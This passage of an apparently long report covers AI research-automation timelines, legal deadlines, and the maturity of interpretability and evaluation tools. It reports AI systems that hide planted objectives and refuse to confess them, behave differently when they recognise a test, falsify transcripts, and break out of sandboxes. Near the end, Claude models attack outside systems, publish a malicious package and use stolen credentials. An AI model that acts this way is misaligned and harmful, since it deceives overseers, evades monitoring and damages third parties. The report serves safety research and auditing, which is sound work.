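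They then extrapolated in several ways. Projecting the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027. Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027, or somewhat later if they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from the same company, and a large error in either would shift several of the dates together.

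METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives a later date. The model tracks *f*, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so the same number of researchers works 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or twice as fast when AI does half the tasks and ten times as fast when it does 90%. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows. The model starts with 25–50% of tasks automated in January 2026, algorithms becoming five times as efficient each year, and computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029.

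In the median simulation, *f* passes 99% in 2032. The assumptions are deliberately conservative, in that AI never automates every task and never develops better judgement than people about which experiments to run. The date depends most on how quickly further improvements to algorithms get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Both would have to be unfavourable to rapid automation to push the date past 2036.

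The November evidence bears on the model's starting point. Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Training compute also drives progress, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up must be roughly the square of the algorithmic one, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

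In METR's model, a tenfold speed-up means that *f* is already 90%. Raising *f* to 99% takes between 36 and 24,000 times as much effective compute, across the range of values the model allows. At the starting growth rates, effective compute rises 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so this increase would take about 1.4 to 3.9 years and end between 2028 and 2030. This calculation is rough because Cotra's speed-up and the model's are not quite the same quantity, but it suggests that the 2032 date was late partly because of where the model started.

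Some reasons to expect a later date still hold despite the new evidence. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* summarises a spring 2026 forecast that gave a 19% chance that AI would matter more to a company's research than all its human staff by the end of 2027, with a median of early 2031. AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to check, but these make up little of today's AI research, and AI still made silly errors in experiments. METR's figures mostly cover checkable tasks, so they don't refute this.

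Forecasts have also moved a long way in a year, and not always in the same direction, so a need date fixed in January would have had to change by the end of the year. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and they later revised this to 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

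### The legal and political calendar

Laws also set dates, which are easier to plan around. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As The Paypers reported in November 2026, it will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time and, from 2028, will also require annual independent audits of large developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

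By 2028, auditors will therefore need methods they can defend, however fast AI advances. But if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a company could decide before the first compulsory audit whether to hand its research over to the AI. The reporting rules would apply by then, but they are useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

International dates are less firm. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Anyone drafting its inspection rules will want to know by mid-2027 which kinds of inspection work. After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said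 they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, but neither government has set a date for that.

Anthropic has promised a proposal on independent evaluators working inside AI companies, due on 15 December 2026, and another on controlling the pace of development, due on 15 January 2027. It may instead explain why it decided not to publish the second.

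### From an arrival date to a start date

A forecast of when AI will reach a threshold becomes useful to someone building a tool once they subtract the work that has to come first:

latest start date = arrival date − (time to agree + time to install + time to test under attack + time to build)

"Time to agree" covers persuading the people who will rely on the tool to accept it and settling what they will do with the results. "Time to test under attack" covers letting skilled people try to defeat the tool and fixing what they break. The formula assumes the steps happen one after another. If two steps can happen at the same time, only the longer one counts.

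Suppose a tool must be working when an Automated Coder arrives, and needs 12 months to build, 4 to test under attack, 6 to install and 6 to agree on, or 28 months in all. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave forecasts for the arrival of an Automated Coder. Lifland's median was January 2030. Counting back 28 months gives a start date of September 2027, nine months after December 2026. Lifland's 10th percentile, the date by which the forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of arrival, was June 2027. Work would have had to start by February 2025 to meet that date, so a team starting in December 2026 would be 22 months late.

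Negotiating during construction would save six months and move the second start date to August 2025, which is still in the past. Skipping the test under attack would save four more months, but nobody would know whether the tool worked against someone trying to cheat.

### Why plan for an early arrival

Start dates for the same forecaster and the same tool differed by more than two and a half years depending on the percentile chosen. A plan built around the median has about an even chance of being late. That would be acceptable if being a month late were about as bad as being a month early.

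Operations researchers have a formula for cases where being early and being late do unequal harm. They usually explain it with a newspaper seller deciding how many copies to stock. If each month early does harm *E* and each month late does harm *L*, the planner minimises the expected harm by aiming for the percentile *E*/(*E* + *L*) of the forecast. Equal harms give the median. If a month late is nine times as harmful as a month early, the formula gives 1/(1 + 9), or the 10th percentile. An irreversible loss of control could justify an even earlier percentile, although forecasts are least reliable at their extremes.

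Another advantage of the early percentile is that forecasters disagree about it less. In August, the three authors' 10th percentiles for an Automated Coder fell between January and June 2027. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90th percentiles from April 2030 to October 2070. Forecasters can therefore agree on when a tool should be ready even if their 90th percentiles are forty years apart.

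Planning early has drawbacks if AI comes late. In the example, a tool ready for June 2027 would be 31 months early if AI arrived at Lifland's median date. Someone would have to pay for its upkeep and retest it on each new generation of models, and some of the work might be wasted if those models were built differently. Rushing also favours tools that people already know how to build over slower research that might produce better ones. Governments that imposed costly inspections years before anyone needed them could lose support for later ones. These drawbacks are smallest for tools that are useful on today's models anyway, such as a better test for models that cheat on their tasks, and largest for specialised equipment that only a treaty would require.

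Applied to the main checks, this reasoning gives the following dates.

| What must be working | Event that sets the date | Date to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of how much AI speeds up AI research | AI doubles the pace of progress | Already past, by Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 |
| Tests for hidden aims before a hand-off | A Superhuman AI Researcher enters internal use | Early 2027 |
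| Chip tracking for a US–China deal | The same, since the deal is meant to prevent runaway automated research | Early 2027 |
| Audit methods that independent auditors can defend | The first compulsory audits in Illinois | 2028 |
| Evidence that superintelligence would be safe | Governments decide whether to end a pause | Set by the governments, 2040 in the *AI 2040* scenario |

Early 2027 is only weeks or months away, so on the fast forecasts, a tool that still needs a year of work has already missed its latest start date. On METR's simple model, the same tool might have about five years to spare before full automation. All these dates assume no deliberate slowdown in AI. If governments or companies did slow it down, each month of delay would allow another month to finish the tools.

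## Interpretability: what it must be able to do, and how fast it is improving

The test for hidden aims depends on interpretability more than any other check due in early 2027 does. How good the tools have to be depends on what people want to conclude from them. An auditor looking for a hint can use a tool that is often wrong, but a company about to let AI run its research needs much stronger evidence. The uses fall under three standards.

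| Standard | What the tool must do | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Point an investigator to something worth checking by other means | A developer auditing its own model with several methods; anyone investigating an incident | Now |
| Detection | Find most serious problems, with a known miss rate | Independent auditors and regulators | 2028, when compulsory audits begin in Illinois |
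| Assurance | Support the conclusion that a model has no dangerous hidden aim | A company about to hand over its research; governments deciding whether to end a pause or halt | Early 2027 for the hand-off, on the fast forecasts |

So the hardest standard may come due before the middle one.

A tool that detects most dangerous models can still fall far short of assuring a company that its model is safe. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden aim. If it checks the model with a tool that catches 80% of such models and never raises a false alarm, and the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). To bring it down to 0.1%, the tool would have to catch about 99% of such models, and somebody would have to show that it does. Catching 300 out of 300 test models would be barely enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the tool misses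 fewer than 1%, and only if the test models resemble the real ones.

### From single neurons to written explanations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The first researchers to study them looked at neurons, the individual units that produce the numbers. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), recounts that between 2014 and 2020 they found neurons in vision models that responded to cars or to wheels. They also saw that the car neuron relied partly on input from neurons that detected wheels below the car. In 2021 Anthropic began applying this approach to language models. It soon found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, but most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

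The jumble comes from superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. Mathematically, each pattern is a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call these directions features. Features seldom interfere with each other, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions and any one passage involves only a few concepts.

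A sparse autoencoder is a small network that recovers features from activations. Given a list of activations *h*, it computes a strength *fᵢ* for each of a large number of candidate features, then rebuilds the list by adding up the features' directions *dᵢ* in those strengths:

ĥ = Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Training minimises ‖*h* − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activations *h*. The second pushes nearly all the feature strengths *fᵢ* to zero, so that a few features must account for each list of activations, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A person or another AI then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and names the feature. Researchers can also raise a feature's strength to see what changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

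By 2024 Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case about 3% have been found. This percentage is a poor measure of progress because researchers choose how many features the autoencoder can find, and the billion is a guess. A count also gives a feature for sarcasm the same weight as a feature for misleading an auditor, so a team could find 97% of the features and still miss the ones that matter for safety.

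Other technical measures have the same weakness. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model, and learned little about whether the technique was useful. The choice of which unit to analyse is also open again. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap went back to single neurons in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. If neurons turn out to be the better unit, the feature count will have measured progress on the wrong unit.

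Features show which concepts are active in a model, and circuit tracing shows how one leads to the next. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, using a tool that Fortune (2025) compared to a brain scan. Researchers also used it to show that the model plans its rhymes ahead when writing verse. They were still finding circuits by hand, however, and had mapped only a few of the millions Amodei expects to exist.

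A probe is simpler. Researchers collect activations from passages they have labelled, for example as honest or dishonest, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The formula is usually a weighted sum of the activations, so a probe takes very little compute to run. But *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a 2025 review, cautions that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, not causes. A probe trained on lies written by researchers might respond to their writing style rather than to dishonesty. Nobody has a large labelled collection of real scheming to use instead.

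The newest methods train one model to describe another's activations in words. One kind, the activation oracle, can learn only from questions about activations whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) avoids this limit by training two models together. The first turns a list of activations into a short explanation, and the second rebuilds the activations from that explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the theory that an explanation good enough to rebuild the activations must contain much of the information in them. By the end of joint training, the models recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30–40% at the start.

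This procedure doesn't directly reward explanations for being true. The researchers tested one explanation, which suggested that Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, converted the text back into activations, and added the resulting difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is decent evidence that the explanation described something the model was using. But explanations also contain invented details, such as a king who isn't in the passage. Readers can check these details against the passage, but claims about the model's motives are much harder to check. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

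Anthropic published another technique, the "J-lens", in July 2026. It came from a book-length paper comparing some of Claude's internal computations to a theory of conscious thought (Bergmann, 2026, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*). By November, Shone and Dunlap were using it to choose which neurons to study. New methods now appear within months of each other, and researchers adopt them quickly.

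### Amodei's forecast and the goal for 2027

The long-run aim in Amodei's essay is a check-up for AI models, like a medical scan, that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. If progress continued on its April 2025 trajectory, Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The essay also warns that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before such a scan is likely to be ready.

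Amodei set a nearer goal for Anthropic, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This wording is almost identical to the detection standard. The MRI would be more ambitious, but even a high probability of finding problems might not be enough for assurance.

### Tests on models with planted aims

To test whether a method can find a hidden aim, researchers need a model that has one. For Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), one team secretly trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The team invented 52 such errors. One was giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, so the model put chocolate in omelettes. The team trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it then exploited the other five without further training,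 which showed that it had acquired a general aim. The team also trained it never to admit that aim.

Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the aim, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. On the best team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes by using a sparse autoencoder to locate training documents about reward-model errors. An ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt later worked equally well, so the result did not show that interpretability tools were necessary.

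The autoencoder did help with a harder question, which was why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for the recipe turned up only other recipes, but the features active as the model wrote it included some about reward-model errors. The researchers turned these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic concluded that the experiment couldn't show whether interpretability helps in real audits. Only four teams took part, and a real model's problem may not come from a small set of documents that fully explains it.

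In March 2026, a larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues), planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. *AuditBench* combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

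The agent found the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to over 50%. They were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and they relied on a helper model to write varied prompts. White-box tools, which use the model's internals, had mixed results. Activation oracles were the best of these, and sparse autoencoders helped less often.

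Models that had learned a planted behaviour from documents describing it were also much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. This makes it hard to know what the scores mean for a model that developed an aim by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions more generally that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

The scoring was also generous, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and one correct guess counted as success, however many of the others were wrong. A real auditor would have to work out which guess was right, if any. Even if a tool succeeded on all 56 models, that would rule out only a miss rate above about 5%. If a company thought there was a 10% chance that its model had a hidden problem, and a tool that catches such problems half the time found nothing, the chance would still be about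 5%.

No benchmark has run long enough to show how fast interpretability is improving. The closest evidence comes from a model with a hidden aim that Anthropic used in 2025 and again in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor using the new written explanations found the hidden aim 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other interpretability tools. The only team without the data in 2025 had failed, so this was progress on the hardest version of the task, although one human team and an AI auditor aren't directly comparable.

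If repeated attempts were independent, at least one in ten attempts would find the aim 72–80% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because they use the same tool on the same model. The auditor would also have to pick a correct report from the ten without already knowing the aim.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output, by itself, contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, for three reasons. The agent tended to use a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It followed false leads, because some tools made harmless models look suspicious and others produced long lists of mostly irrelevant features. And it sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as an ordinary quirk.

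This gap matters for the schedule because a laboratory result may overstate how close a tool is to working in an audit. Part of the gap is easy to close. The best black-box tools were existing ones that the researchers had extended to try many prompts per request and return all the results, which left the agent less opportunity to give up early. Poor judgement of the evidence is harder to fix, because judging it well requires knowing what normal behaviour looks like.

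*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy. Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, would train one model on a large collection of experiments on another, until the first could answer questions about the second, such as whether it has an objective that its own answers wouldn't reveal. The first model would have to support its answers with data that people could check. As of July 2026 this was a research plan, with a first stage meant to test whether the idea works.

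### Interpretability on production models

Anthropic already uses interpretability to examine its models before release. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, written explanations of its activations suggested that it had wrongly inferred the user was a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the problem to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. In another case, explanations suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. Both findings are leads in the table's sense, and other evidence confirmed the first.

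By November the company was applying such tools more systematically. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process behind the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores how strongly the internal evidence connects a given state to something the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence linked a substantive choice to the model treating the situation as a test. cheema complains that the card gives little idea of how those choices changed. Researchers also cannot directly check such readings, because nobody can observe what a model believes. They can only confirm that the readings rise and fall when they should, such as falling when a test becomes more realistic.

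Interpretability is only part of Anthropic's case that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models actually received, and the alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support a stronger conclusion to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. The report also discusses why Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Incidents during cybersecurity tests prompted that change, not findings from a model's internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same "low" rating.

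Outside investigators have had less access. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, METR and Redwood Research relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR could not run the main model involved. It found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*) searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of interpretability. Seven months earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of the Google DeepMind team, had warned that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning.

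In that December 2025 essay, the DeepMind team announced that it had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it could measure practical progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both are leading groups with good reason to want useful results sooner, but they now put less effort into full reverse-engineering, which was the most direct route to assurance.

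Anthropic does not appear to have announced whether it still expects to meet Amodei's 2027 goal. Less than a month remains if "by 2027" meant the start of the year, and about thirteen months if it meant the end. The evidence so far falls well short of showing that interpretability can reliably detect most problems. Anthropic's later target, which it retired in October 2026, was only that interpretability should add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that all recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, but a method can add a useful signal and still miss most problems. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing in September that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques to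 keep up.

Inside Anthropic, interpretability is at about level 7 on the nine-step readiness scale as a source of leads, because prototypes work in real audits. As a detector, it is nearer level 4, with partial success at detecting planted aims in the laboratory. For assurance, it is at level 2, because researchers have a concept but no experiment showing that it can work. The tools also need further work for each new model. Anthropic warned that applying them to a frontier model might take longer than the time available before release, so even a mature method could produce results too late.

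### How much an unreliable tool adds

Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. The intuitive argument for it is that a deceptive AI can say whatever its examiners want to hear, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda objects that people who argue this way notice the flaws of behavioural testing but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. Superposition and errors in the tools prevent very confident conclusions even if no model tries to disguise its activations. For example, an explanation that recovers 80% of the variation in a model's activations could miss a hidden aim in the remaining 20%. Without a breakthrough, Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to be highly reliable against superintelligence, but admits that this is a forecast about future research, which large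 numbers of AI researchers could overturn.

This is a strong argument against planning on assurance by early 2027, but a much weaker one against using the tools for leads. Nanda still favours them as one part of a mixed defence, because their mistakes should differ from those of other methods, and Amodei thinks each advance helps even if the full scan never arrives in time. *AuditBench* provides some support for using them this way. White-box tools did worse on average, but in one group of models activation oracles revealed the opposition to AI regulation in 88% of audits, while conversation alone never did.

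As with Bowman's bumpers, how much an interpretability tool adds to behavioural tests depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Suppose the tests miss 30% of misaligned models. Adding a tool that independently catches 40% of misaligned models would reduce the share missed to 18%, but a tool that catches only models the tests already caught would leave it at 30%. A developer could also destroy this independence by retraining a model until the tool found nothing, since that would reward activations that only look harmless.

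Black-box methods may be getting weaker in the meantime. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in models that answered clinical questions, then had an AI agent look for them. With black-box tools, the agent did better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). If future models write out less of their reasoning, white-box tools could overtake black-box ones even without improving.

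## Evaluations: what they must be able to show, and how long they stay useful

As long as interpretability provides little more than leads to investigate, most of the evidence about how a model will behave has to come from testing. What a test must show depends on the decision. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to find out whether a model can break into power companies before anyone uses it to do so. A company handing its research over to a model already knows the model is capable, and needs to estimate how often it will misbehave when the stakes are high. A competitor or a foreign government may doubt whatever the company reports, and needs a reason to believe it.

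Progress on one of these doesn't necessarily help with the others. Even a perfect test of hacking skill doesn't show whether a model would hack unprompted, and a careful study of the model's behaviour does little to reassure someone who suspects the company of leaving out the bad results.

### Building a capability test

To build a capability test, researchers collect tasks, decide how to score them, and give the model tools and time to attempt them. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model edits the code, and a program runs the project's tests to see whether the edit worked. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the model must work out the rules and goal of small game-like environments, all of which people could solve.

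Evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that fails to break into a well-defended test server may have had poor tools, too little time or a reason to hide its ability. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. The higher figure matters more for safety, because customers and anyone who steals the model can also improve the tools around it.

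Leading models had scored under 1% in March, so ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to solved in eight months. SWE-bench Verified lasted longer and stopped being useful for different reasons. In February 2026, 18 months after releasing it, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Faulty grading matters little while models fail most tasks. But if 5% of the tasks are impossible to pass, a model can't honestly score above 95%, and a small difference between two models near that score may reflect only the faults.

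A benchmark can lose its value for safety well before any model scores 100%. Its main safety use is to rule out a dangerous ability, and it can do that only while models still fail it.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR tried to avoid a fixed maximum score by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing.

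METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

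A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. If β is 1 and the curve holds at high success rates, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has been running out of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in early 2026, the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI noted. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above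 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it analysed the runs.

Longer tasks take a lot of skilled work to prepare. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each take an expert a month, and had three experts attempt each one, that would require 150 person-months, or twelve and a half years of work, before testing any model. The experts could work in parallel, but their attempts would still take at least a month.

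Month-long jobs also tend to involve colleagues, background knowledge and goals that nobody has fully specified, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them. Models do worse on messier work, so a time horizon measured on these tasks may overstate what models can do in a real job.

### Tests that wear out faster than people can build them

In November 2025, METR (2025) reported that models could complete many of its original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, and that it had been building longer ones. It released the larger set on 29 January 2026. METR (2026) described even that set as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February.

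| Test | Released | Trouble reported | Time between | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | Leaked problems and faulty grading |
| METR's original tasks | March 2025 | November 2025 | 8 months | Models could complete many of them |
| METR's expanded tasks | January 2026 | February 2026 | About 1 month | Too few tasks that models failed |
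| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | November 2026 | 8 months | A model scored 100% |

Making the hardest tasks four times as long leaves room for the horizon to double twice. That would take about 14 months at the pace in METR's original paper, one doubling about every seven months, or eight months if the horizon doubles every four. A team that began work when the old test stopped being useful and took six months to build a new one would get about eight months of use from it in the first case and two in the second. Evaluators therefore have to start on the next test while they are still using the current one.

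AI can shorten some of this work. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, then compared it with a programme that paid people to do the same. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where the paid programme took weeks to months. But the comparison was possible because people could judge whether an attack had succeeded, and it is harder to grade a month of research, or work that no person could do.

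METR is also studying how benchmark scores translate into effects on real work. Such studies have no maximum score, but they can take longer than a company is willing to wait. Capability tests for tasks that take people a few hours are at level 9 on the nine-step readiness scale, since evaluators use them routinely on commercial models. Tests for tasks that take people several weeks are at about level 3.

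### How many trials a rare failure takes

A capable model may still be safe to use if it almost never misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

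Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A claim that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does. A standard this strict is reasonable because a company whose AI agents carry out ten million tasks a day would have ten incidents a day at a rate of one in a million.

Running three million short conversations would be feasible, but running that many long tasks would be much harder. Some of the worst behaviour of 2026 appeared in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Ten thousand copies of a model, running day and night, would need about four months to complete three million ten-hour trials.

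The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which the model will be used. Three million versions of one scenario count as closer to one trial than to three million. Running more trials doesn't help if the tests leave out the circumstances that cause the failure.

### When models recognise a test

A fair sample is still not enough if the model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, those trials are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises 99% of three million tests, only 30,000 informative trials remain, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, even though the tester sees the same clean record.

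This seems to be a practical problem. In 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, treating the situation as a test appeared to influence a substantive choice. Those choices could have been harmless, so the figure doesn't mean the model would have behaved badly in 43% of real cases. But nobody can apply the 3/*n* formula to those transcripts with much confidence.

Models also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic took transcripts in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems. It stopped each one just before a harmful step and asked several models whether the systems were real. On two of the transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.1 answered correctly about 65% and 79% of the time, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so at most 22% of the time.

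More realistic tests would help, but better models also detect subtler clues that they are being tested, such as AI-sounding messages from supposed colleagues. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks, but that argument weakens as models improve.

### Four attacks on real systems

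Those transcripts came from four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. In each, a Claude model was attempting a cybersecurity exercise that required it to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into outside organisations' systems.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation.

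Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July, when the company considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

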